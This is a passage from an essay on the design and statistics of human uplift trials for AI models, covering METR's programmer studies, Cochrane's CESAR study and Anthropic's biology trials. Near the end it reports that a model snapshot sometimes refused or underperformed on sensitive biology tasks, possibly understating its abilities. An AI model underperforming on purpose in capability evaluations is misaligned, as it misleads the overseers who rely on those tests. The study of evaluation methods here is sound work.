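| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically significant. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase.

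The main reason is that people avoided working without AI. Some programmers declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Cutting the pay to $50 an hour probably discouraged more people, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

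The study also had smaller problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. The change among returning programmers is also less informative than it looks, because the ten who came back were willing to work without AI for a third of the original pay.

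### How selection hides a speed-up

Suppose programmers have 60 routine tasks and 40 tasks that suit AI well. A routine task takes 5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it. A task that suits AI takes 10 hours without it and 4 with it. The table shows what happens if the programmers withhold half of the tasks that suit AI and then abandon half of those that the computer assigns to the no-AI group.

| Tasks in the trial | Average without AI | Average with AI | Time saved |
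|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 7.0 hours | 4.3 hours | 39% |
| After withholding | 6.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 30% |
| After withholding and abandoning | 5.7 hours | 4.4 hours | 23% |

When programmers withhold tasks, the comparison is still fair but the remaining tasks are unrepresentative, so 30% is correct for those tasks. Abandoning tasks is worse because it removes long tasks from only one group. Adjusting for the programmers' estimates would correct part of that error, but it can't recover tasks that nobody submitted. If the people who benefit most from AI also refuse to join, the estimate falls further.

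How much this matters depends on whether people know which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial they judged its overall effect poorly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. Their expectations may therefore have been somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no confidence intervals.

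TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing data. It estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that these were the ones that gained most. This is a guess about people and tasks that nobody observed, but it suggests that selection could hide a large part of the effect.

### What carries over to novices

A misuse study avoids the problem of withheld tasks because the researchers assign everyone the same task. Recording time also matters less when the main outcome is whether a person succeeds. And novices have no established AI workflow for the task to give up.

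Refusal to join is a problem for AI studies as well as clinical trials. Most uplift studies assign each person to one arm throughout, so a volunteer for an eight-week study risks eight weeks without AI. Heavy users are probably the least willing to accept this, and they may also be the most skilled with AI. Without them, the study would underestimate how useful the model is to such users.

Dropping out is a greater danger. Suppose 45 of 100 people with the model succeed and 30 of 100 controls would succeed if everyone stayed, so the uplift would be 15 points. Then 20 controls quit, including four who would have succeeded. If the institute counts everyone who quit as a failure, the control rate falls to 26% and the uplift rises to 19 points. If it leaves them out, the control rate rises to 32.5% and the uplift falls to 12.5 points.

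For a dangerous task, the institute should normally count people who quit the no-AI group as failures. This can overstate the danger, but people who give up because the task is too hard without AI have failed. The institute should still ask why people left, since quitting out of annoyance at being denied a chatbot is weaker evidence of the task's difficulty.

A no-AI group should therefore remain workable for short, assigned, well-paid tasks after it has stopped working for professionals doing their own jobs.

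### METR's alternatives

METR proposed six other ways to study productivity. Two would keep the experiment but make it easier to comply with, one by running shorter, more intensive studies, possibly with higher pay, and the other by giving everyone a fixed task. A third would assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to put off more programmers and have less statistical power, because it would no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI.

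The other three do without a no-AI group. Researchers could observe how people use AI, ask them about it, or test AI agents working alone. METR has tried the first two. A study by Amy Deng, listed in METR's research notes (*Notas de investigación*), explored whether 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code could put an upper limit on productivity gains. In a survey about AI use around March 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced, a useful distinction because people with AI may take on different tasks. But respondents can be wrong, like the programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

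METR's November 2026 pilot, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, used the fixed-task design. Every participant tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. This design didn't require anyone to work without AI or let anyone choose a convenient task. The drawback is that the pilot can't show how much either model adds to a programmer working alone.

### How medical trials change their control

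Drug trials face a similar problem when a better treatment appears, because doctors can't ethically withhold it from the control group. Standard care in the prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE was initially hormone therapy. In 2015 the trial's results showed that adding the chemotherapy drug docetaxel lengthened survival, and the investigators allowed docetaxel as part of standard care. Steroids similarly became part of usual care in RECOVERY after the trial showed that dexamethasone worked.

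In both trials the successful drug became part of the background care for later arms, so those comparisons measured what another drug added to it. But AI models usually replace one another. Someone with model D has little use for model A, so a closer match for AI is a trial in which the winning treatment becomes the control that the remaining treatments have to beat.

Greenstreet and colleagues studied that design. As described earlier, keeping data from before the change can make it harder for a remaining treatment to win, because the new control was often promoted partly by luck. They prove that, when all treatments start together, this also holds with several analyses left, provided that the upper limits, and the lower limits if there are any, are never negative. With a negative lower limit, keeping the old data can help. They also warn that limits chosen for the original control no longer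 guarantee the planned rate of false alarms once the control changes.

Discarding the old data means accepting lower power or recruiting more people. Suppose model A becomes the control when model B's arm has recruited 32 of its planned 63 people. If the institute ignores everyone recruited so far and adds only about 32 people to each group, its power to detect a half-standard-deviation difference between the models is about 52%. To get back to 80%, it must recruit about 63 new people for each group, as if the comparison had just started.

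An uplift platform can avoid this by changing its control when most people use a certain model, or on a date set in advance, rather than because that model did well in the trial. The new control is then no more likely than any other arm to have done well by luck, and the institute can keep the earlier results of people randomized between A and B over the same period. Unlike a medical trial, the platform can also bring back the old control later, because working without AI for a day does not harm participants.

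### Four comparisons for four decisions

Experts told Paskov and colleagues that the right control depends on the question and researchers may need to consult the people who will use the answer. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so even a "no-AI" group has some technology. METR's first trial banned generative AI but allowed ordinary search engines, some of which use AI.

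| Comparison group | Question it answers | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | How much has AI added to what people can do? | Whether society needs new protections against a danger |
| Internet search as it now is | What does the model add to what anyone can look up? | Whether the model needs safeguards |
| Best model already available | What does this release change? | Whether to delay or restrict this release |
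| Frozen open-weight reference model | How far have models advanced since a fixed point? | Whether progress calls for a new assessment |

The no-AI group shows the total effect of AI most clearly. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an online essay, recommends four experiments, the first of which compares people without AI to people with the latest AI. In a misuse study, the no-AI group needs supervision and a search tool with no AI features. It also becomes less realistic every year, because fewer people work without AI.

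Current internet search is a realistic comparison because people could use it instead of the model, but AI answers in search results are turning it into a weak form of AI access. If search improves as fast as the models do, measured uplift can stay flat while novices become far more capable. A government that looked only at uplift might think nothing had changed.

The best available model is the natural comparison for a developer, because restricting a new model achieves little if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But the institute has to decide what "available" means. A weaker model whose safeguards anyone can remove may be more useful for misuse than a powerful one that refuses to help. If every developer uses this comparison, each can truthfully say that its release adds little to its competitors' models, even as all the models become more dangerous. A government should therefore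 ask for the total uplift as well.

This comparison can sometimes require few resources. One expert suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers use gradual product launches, in which some people get a new model before others. If the company sets the order by region or server capacity rather than by who seems most likely to benefit, people still waiting can serve as the comparison group without giving up any AI they already have.

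The institute can keep a reference model unchanged for years if the model has open weights, which anyone can download, because it can run its own copy that no developer can update or retire. The institute can also use a reference model to check whether people are getting better at using AI.

That helps answer how well people would do with a model after a few more years of practice, a question one expert told Paskov and colleagues was often confused with current uplift. But after three years, working with a frozen model may seem almost as bad as working without AI, and participants may refuse, drop out or secretly use something better. A reference model therefore postpones METR's problem, since it will eventually need replacing too.

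For dangerous tasks, current internet search seems to be the best main comparison, with a reference model in a second group and a small supervised no-AI group. For professional work, few people would accept a no-AI group, so the best available model and a reference model are more practical comparisons. Paskov and colleagues' experts favored standard sets of controls for common settings, which would make it easier to compare results from different institutes.

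### How small steps hide a large rise

Suppose 30% of novices succeed at a task with internet search, and four successive models each raise the rate by 8 points. With the fourth model, 62% succeed. If the developer adds safeguards only when a model gains at least 10 points on its predecessor, it never adds any, even though the success rate has doubled.

Statistical tests can make this worse. With 200 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the standard error of a comparison is about 5 points. A true gain of 8 points then has only about a 36% chance of being statistically significant. There is about a 17% chance that none of the four comparisons is significant, in which case the developer could honestly publish four reports of "no significant uplift over the previous model".

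Adding the four gains together reveals the rise, but not very precisely. If the four comparisons use separate groups of people, their variances add:

standard error of the total = √(5² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = 10 points.

If the estimates match the true gains, the total is 32 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 52. Comparing the fourth model directly with internet search would give an interval of about 22 to 42 and need only 400 people, while the four comparisons need 1,600. To make the chain as precise as the direct comparison, the institute would have to quadruple every group, for a total of 6,400 people.

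Bias also adds up across comparisons, and larger groups wouldn't fix it. If each of four comparisons understates the gain by 2 points because some people given the older model secretly used the newer one, the total gain will be 8 points too low.

Reusing each model's results in the next comparison may look like a way to avoid the extra error. The institute would test model A once, then use the same scores to judge model B. But in the sum

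(A − search) + (B − A) = B − search,

A's scores cancel out, leaving only the difference between the latest model's results and those of controls from an earlier period, including any drift since then. A chain of comparisons protects against drift only if the institute tests each older model again alongside the newer one.

### Linking an old comparison to a new one

When the institute does replace its main comparison, it can run the old and new ones side by side for a while. Suppose it is moving from internet search to a reference model, R. For four months it assigns 50 people a month to each, and people with R do better by 20 points. A year later it tests model D only against R and finds a gain of 15 points. D's estimated uplift over internet search is then

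(D − R) + (R − search) = 15 + 20 = 35 points.

The first difference comes from the new trial, and the second, called the link, comes from the overlap. If each has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their sum is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 49. The next table shows the effect of a longer or shorter overlap if the comparison of D with R stayed the same size.

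| People per group during the overlap | Standard error of the link | Standard error of D's uplift over search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |

The platform needs a comparison group during those months anyway, so an overlap with 200 people per group requires at most 200 extra participants, and fewer if some of the models already in the trial still need search controls. Having more than 400 people per group reduces the error only slightly, because most of the remaining error comes from D's own trial.

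Adding participants could be expensive. The novice laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a note by Luca Righetti for METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per participant, so 200 more would cost $2.5 million at the average rate. Righetti reports that most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure should be less than half of this. Righetti adds that another model is easy to include once the participants are there. However, splitting the same number of people among more groups would make every comparison less precise.

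Any error in the link affects all later models equally. If the overlap makes R look 5 points too good, every later model's uplift over search will be 5 points too high, and testing more models won't reduce the error. The error doesn't affect comparisons among those models. Each further change of reference model adds another link with its own error, so the institute should change it rarely, perhaps every year or two.

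The link also assumes that R's advantage over search stays the same. If practice raises it from 20 points during the overlap to 25 a year later, D's uplift over search is 40 points, and the linked estimate of 35 is too low. If better search results shrink R's advantage, the linked estimate is too high.

A small permanent search group avoids that assumption. If the institute recruited about 67 search controls alongside the 200 people testing D, it could compare the two groups directly with the same standard error of 7.1 points. Three successive models would require about 200 controls in total, the same number of people as the overlap. Beyond three models, the link needs fewer people, but the permanent group still shows whether R's lead over search has changed. The extra controls are worth recruiting when the results could justify removing safeguards.

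## Studies that already test one AI system after another

In 2013, before anyone ran uplift studies of language models, the psychologist David Mohr and colleagues proposed Continuous Evaluation of Evolving Behavioral Intervention Technologies (CEEBIT), a way to test health apps that change faster than trials can finish. According to *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, an organization would offer patients several apps at once, track their results, and remove the apps that did worse than the others. It could also account for new versions and change who was eligible as the evidence came in.

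As described, the study compares the apps only with each other. It can find the best app, but it can't show whether that app helps more than no app.

CEEBIT seems to have remained a proposal. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science*, a 2016 paper by some of CEEBIT's proposers, still called it a "proposed methodology". *Smartphone-Based Psychotherapeutic Micro-Interventions to Improve Mood in a Real-World Setting*, a 2016 study of mood-improving video clips, mentioned it only as an option for future research. In 2015, *Trials of Intervention Principles*, by Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, proposed another approach, testing the idea behind an app instead of one version of its software.

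Ethics approval was one obstacle. The 2016 paper asked ethics boards not to make researchers "lock down" an app when patients give consent. Researchers running an uplift platform would be asking for less, because each snapshot stays fixed and a new version gets its own arm.

### CESAR, a platform study of AI tools

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical research, has gone further. A systematic review gathers all the relevant studies on a question and can take more than a year. Many reviewers already use software to speed this up. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a survey in which 89% of 253 respondents had used an automation tool. Many had abandoned one, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well the tools performed.

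Cochrane's CESAR study is explicitly modeled on clinical platform trials. Its protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, describes how researchers compare AI tools with the usual human-only process for screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. Because all the comparisons run under one master protocol, researchers can add or remove tools without restarting the study.

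Developers submitted 48 tools in late 2025, but the study had room for only two. Cochrane staff first rejected tools that were immature, too expensive or unsuited to the three tasks, which left 18. They scored these and sent the top nine to a group of seven volunteer advisers, who removed two that lacked public evaluation studies and ranked the rest. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered first. The other five form a queue, and Cochrane can bring one in if a tool in the study fails.

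An uplift platform could use a queue like this when it has more candidates than places. But a ranking from late 2025 soon goes out of date, so the organizers would need to rank the candidates again whenever a place opened.

Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a study of 10 to 15 updates of existing reviews over six to eight months. The researchers allocate the tools by block randomization, which keeps group sizes balanced. For each task, they compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. They measure accuracy, time and ease of use, and grade each error by whether it could change a review's conclusions.

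CESAR compares the human process and the AI tool within the same review updates, so a general change over time should affect both similarly. This protects it from much of the drift that affects a shared control group. Comparing the two tools with each other is harder, because one may get more difficult reviews.

The human comparator also makes mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues report that about 15% of the data items people extract for reviews contain errors, though most are minor. If the researchers treated every human answer as correct, a tool that avoided one of these errors would be marked wrong. Someone has to decide which answer is right whenever the tool and the human disagree.

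Changes to the tools could also affect the results. The researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to measure random variation in the answers, but this wouldn't reveal the effect of an update that a developer made a month later.

### When CESAR drops a tool

The study has two limits for each measure, and a tool that crosses either one should leave.

| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is |
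|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Irrelevant studies excluded in full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity of data extraction | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Major errors in data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |
| Usability score out of 100 | Below 57 | Below 75 |

There was no agreed standard for how good an AI tool should be, so the researchers used expert advice and a survey of users' expectations to set two limits, as Gartlehner explains in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* The futility boundary is a level that three-quarters of users would consider too low, and the non-inferiority margin is one that would satisfy three-quarters of them.

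If a tool finds 17 of 20 relevant studies, or 85%, the upper limit of its confidence interval is about 97%, so the rule keeps it. If it finds 170 of 200, the estimate is the same, but the upper limit falls to about 90%, so the rule drops it. The rule is therefore less likely to drop a tool when there is little evidence about it.

CESAR's use of the term "non-inferiority" is lenient. A tool stays in testing if the optimistic end of its interval reaches the margin, whereas an ordinary non-inferiority test requires the pessimistic end to clear it. Meeting CESAR's criterion means only that the tool might be good enough, which is a reasonable standard for deciding what to keep testing but too weak for declaring a tool safe.

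The rule for major errors needs clarifying, because the upper confidence limit is the pessimistic estimate of an error rate. Read literally, the rule would remove a tool that made no major errors in its first 100 items, since its upper limit would still be about 3.6%. Gartlehner explains that a tool should be dropped when even its most optimistic estimate falls short, which suggests using the lower limit for major errors.

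In an April 2026 public comment on the plans, Bertolucci praised the design but asked whether preset rules or the study's monitoring committee would decide when to remove a tool. Preset rules protect against bias, while a committee is more flexible but harder for outsiders to audit. Gartlehner's table of limits, presented on April 27 at a webinar in the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) series, addresses much of this concern. The committee's freedom to overrule the table would still matter, especially for borderline results.

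CESAR's statistics are exploratory and descriptive, which suits a study of 15 reviews. With two tools, each gets seven or eight reviews. A replacement that entered halfway through would get about four, so one unusually easy review could change its results a lot. The reviews are also a convenience sample, so the results may not hold for other reviews.

Cochrane planned to pilot the protocol with two teams of review authors, run interim analyses in mid-2026 and have results late that year. In mid-October, Tahmasebi and colleagues were still introducing the study and explaining the reasons for it. It is unclear whether CESAR has dropped or added a tool yet, so its main advantage over an ordinary trial is unproven.

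### Anthropic's biology trials

Among AI developers, Anthropic has probably come closest to running an uplift platform, because it has run similar biology trials on one model after another. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial of Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contracting companies, had up to two days to write a plan for a dangerous task. The controls used basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

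After this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it rightly released the model with stricter safeguards.

In a second series of trials, biologists with PhD-level training were asked to write a virology laboratory protocol. Deloitte designed the task and its 96-point rubric, which lists 18 critical failures. Any one of these would make the protocol fail. The scores below come from the system cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

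| Model | Days allowed | Average score (maximum 1) | Average critical failures | Score relative to the trial's own controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32 times |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82 times |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 times |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 | – |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | – | 4.3 | – |

The groups were very small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview, 10 using Opus 4.6 and 6 using only the internet, according to Anthropic. Five runs in which the model worked without a person averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people using it. Anthropic found that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only controls, but a trial this small would often miss a moderate uplift. A comparison of 12 people with 6 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard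 deviations, which would put the average person with the model ahead of 92% of controls.

### Which results Anthropic carried over

In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared each model with the controls from that model's trial. Dividing each score by its ratio to the control score gives control averages of about 0.31 for Sonnet 3.7, 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.34 for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 controls probably did better than the Opus 4 controls because they had four days instead of two.

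Before the trial, Anthropic had registered a doubling of scores as an important warning sign. Scores with Opus 4.5 were 1.97 times those of the new controls, just short of that threshold. Reusing the controls from the Opus 4 trial would have misleadingly put the ratio at about 2.4, above the threshold.

Comparisons between models lacked this protection. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.6 alongside earlier results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4. Opus 4.6 appeared to help less than Opus 4.5, but its users had one day less, and the difference could also be due to chance or to who took part. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was a worse assistant.

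Anthropic also gave different figures for the same older model. It reported a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for Opus 4.5 in November, but 0.61 and 5.6 in February. Regrading might explain this, since both numbers fell, but Anthropic gave no reason in the February card. A platform that reuses old results should record every such change.

The comparison for Mythos Preview very likely reused the Opus 4.6 results. Both averages are 6.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had published the Opus 4.6 average on February 5, almost three weeks before it first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. The April card doesn't give the date when the six controls took part, but it identifies the Opus 4.5 results as coming from an earlier trial, with 10 people using the model and 11 controls. All participants had 16 working hours, but the Opus 4.5 groups could spread them over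 four days instead of three.

Anthropic's threshold also changed. Originally, an average below 4.5 critical failures would also have counted as an important signal. In February, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the limit to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have counted under the old limit but was well above the new one. Anthropic made the change before that result, and its argument is sensible because a single critical failure ruins the protocol. Still, an outside reader can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient, so reporting results against both would have helped.

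The new threshold doesn't use the control group. It depends on how good the protocols are, not on how much the model improved them, so a model could cross the threshold because the study recruited more skilled biologists.

Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview define uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023. Search engines now provide AI answers, so unless Anthropic blocked these for its recent control groups, comparing model users with those groups understates uplift over the 2023 baseline.

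### How the human tests changed

Anthropic's list of evaluations for Mythos 5 no longer includes the virology protocol trial. By then the company was treating its models as able to give significant help with known weapons, so another trial result might not have changed its safeguards. It had shifted its focus to whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. The next table lists the other human tests in the 2026 cards.

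| Model | Task | With the model | Without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Original biology plans | Some of 20 biologists | The rest of the 20 | About twice the controls' score |
| Mythos Preview | Threat scenarios | 10 biologists | None described | No clear advance on earlier models |
| Mythos 5 | Threat scenarios | 5 teams of three | None described | Critical gaps in every plan |
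| Mythos 5 | Chemistry | 7 chemists | 3 chemists | Moderate uplift |
| Mythos 5 | Crop protection | 6 pairs | None described | Two of three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair |
| Mythos 5.1 | Crop protection | 5 pairs | None described | Specialists slightly ahead |

Independent experts graded all of these tasks, but the comparisons became weaker. For Mythos Preview, graders compared the scenarios with their view of earlier models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had experts judge the crop protection plans. They estimated that such work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI, whereas the pairs had taken 16 hours. There was no control group, so this comparison relies on an informed guess, and earlier studies have shown that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves.

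The crop protection exercise paired each biologist with an expert in using language models. Some biologists specialized in plant disease and the others were generalists. The exercise therefore tests whether the model can make up for missing expertise, but it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialists did slightly better. With five or six pairs, one talented participant could have reversed the result, and the graders found it hard to tell the two kinds of submission apart. The result therefore doesn't show that the newer model was less able to make up for missing expertise.

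Because human tests take longer than automated ones, participants generally used an earlier snapshot of the model, without safeguards. For Mythos 5, Anthropic expected this snapshot to have roughly the same dangerous abilities as the released model but had not compared the two directly. Anthropic also found that the snapshot sometimes refused to help or underperformed on a small share of sensitive biology tasks, which could cause the tests to understate uplift.

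### Models without a new trial

Under its general rule, Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its risk assessment. In July 2026 it applied this rule to Opus 5 and ran only automated biology tests, because it had concluded that Mythos 5 was still more capable in that field. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 5 as not advancing the frontier, so the same reasoning would apply to it.

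The rule makes sense for a much weaker model, but Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic ranked it lower based on other evidence, including its weaker performance at improving on earlier attempts. A human trial is most informative when automated tests can't distinguish two models. Having even a small group use each model would have tested whether the ranking also held when people used them.

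Like any trigger based on automated tests, the frontier rule could also miss a model that is simply easier to use.

### Who else repeats trials, and who checks them

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trials for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI, but that survey is too old to show what these companies do now. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation red-teamed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for one week each. In red teaming, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities, but they don't measure a difference from a control group. Outside government, METR has repeated its programmer trial, with the recruitment problems already described.

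*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But the reviewers criticize how much this conclusion depends on a few people. Perhaps fewer than ten experts rated the model, and only three of them judged its help with chemistry. Two of the three rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4, so with this few ratings, the choice of experts can determine the result.

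The reviewers want Anthropic to recruit more experts and expand its human-run evaluations. They also warn that slow evaluations may become impractical or outdated as models improve, and call for new automated tests. These demands conflict unless human testing becomes faster. A standing pool of screened participants and trained graders would help Anthropic expand human testing and speed it up.

They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside groups a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers. They suggest that, at a minimum, an independent group should see the unpublished data and report its own conclusions. This would cost much less than a second trial and could settle basic questions such as when each control took part.

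### How close they come to a platform

| Part of a platform trial | CESAR | Anthropic's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standing protocol | Yes, with a ranked queue of tools | Partly: a common virology task, with changing conditions |
| Concurrent randomization | Randomized tools, with human work in the same reviews | New controls in some trials, but older models' results carried over |
| Stopping rules | Preset limits for removing tools | Thresholds for interpreting results, but no rules for closing arms |
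| Independence | Run by a prospective user of the tools | Run by the developer, with outside graders |
| Reporting | Public protocol before the results | Quick results, but incomplete detail |

CESAR has the design of a small platform study. Its independence is good but imperfect. Cochrane pays the developers a small contribution so that it can hold them to a contract. Gartlehner also works for RTI International, which invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner has disclosed this and reports no personal financial interest in either tool. Preset limits help here because they leave less room for favoring one company.

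Anthropic's trials are better described as a series of separate studies that share some methods. Their main advantage is speed. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before release and published the results in the accompanying card, without the long wait that followed the novice laboratory trial. Early access, short tasks and small groups made this possible, but the small groups also made the results imprecise.

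Anthropic could make its trials more like a platform trial without giving up that speed. For every frontier model, it could randomly assign biologists to the new model, the previous frontier model or internet search, always with the same task and number of days. If the April comparison reused both the Opus 4.6 group and the controls, recruiting new ones alongside the Mythos Preview group would have taken only 16 more participants.

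With ten people in each group, one trial would still have 80% power to detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. But after testing three releases under the same protocol, Anthropic could average the three estimates of uplift over internet search. This would reduce the standard error from about 0.45 to 0.26 standard deviations. The average would show more reliably how much its frontier models help in general, but it wouldn't improve the estimate for any one model.
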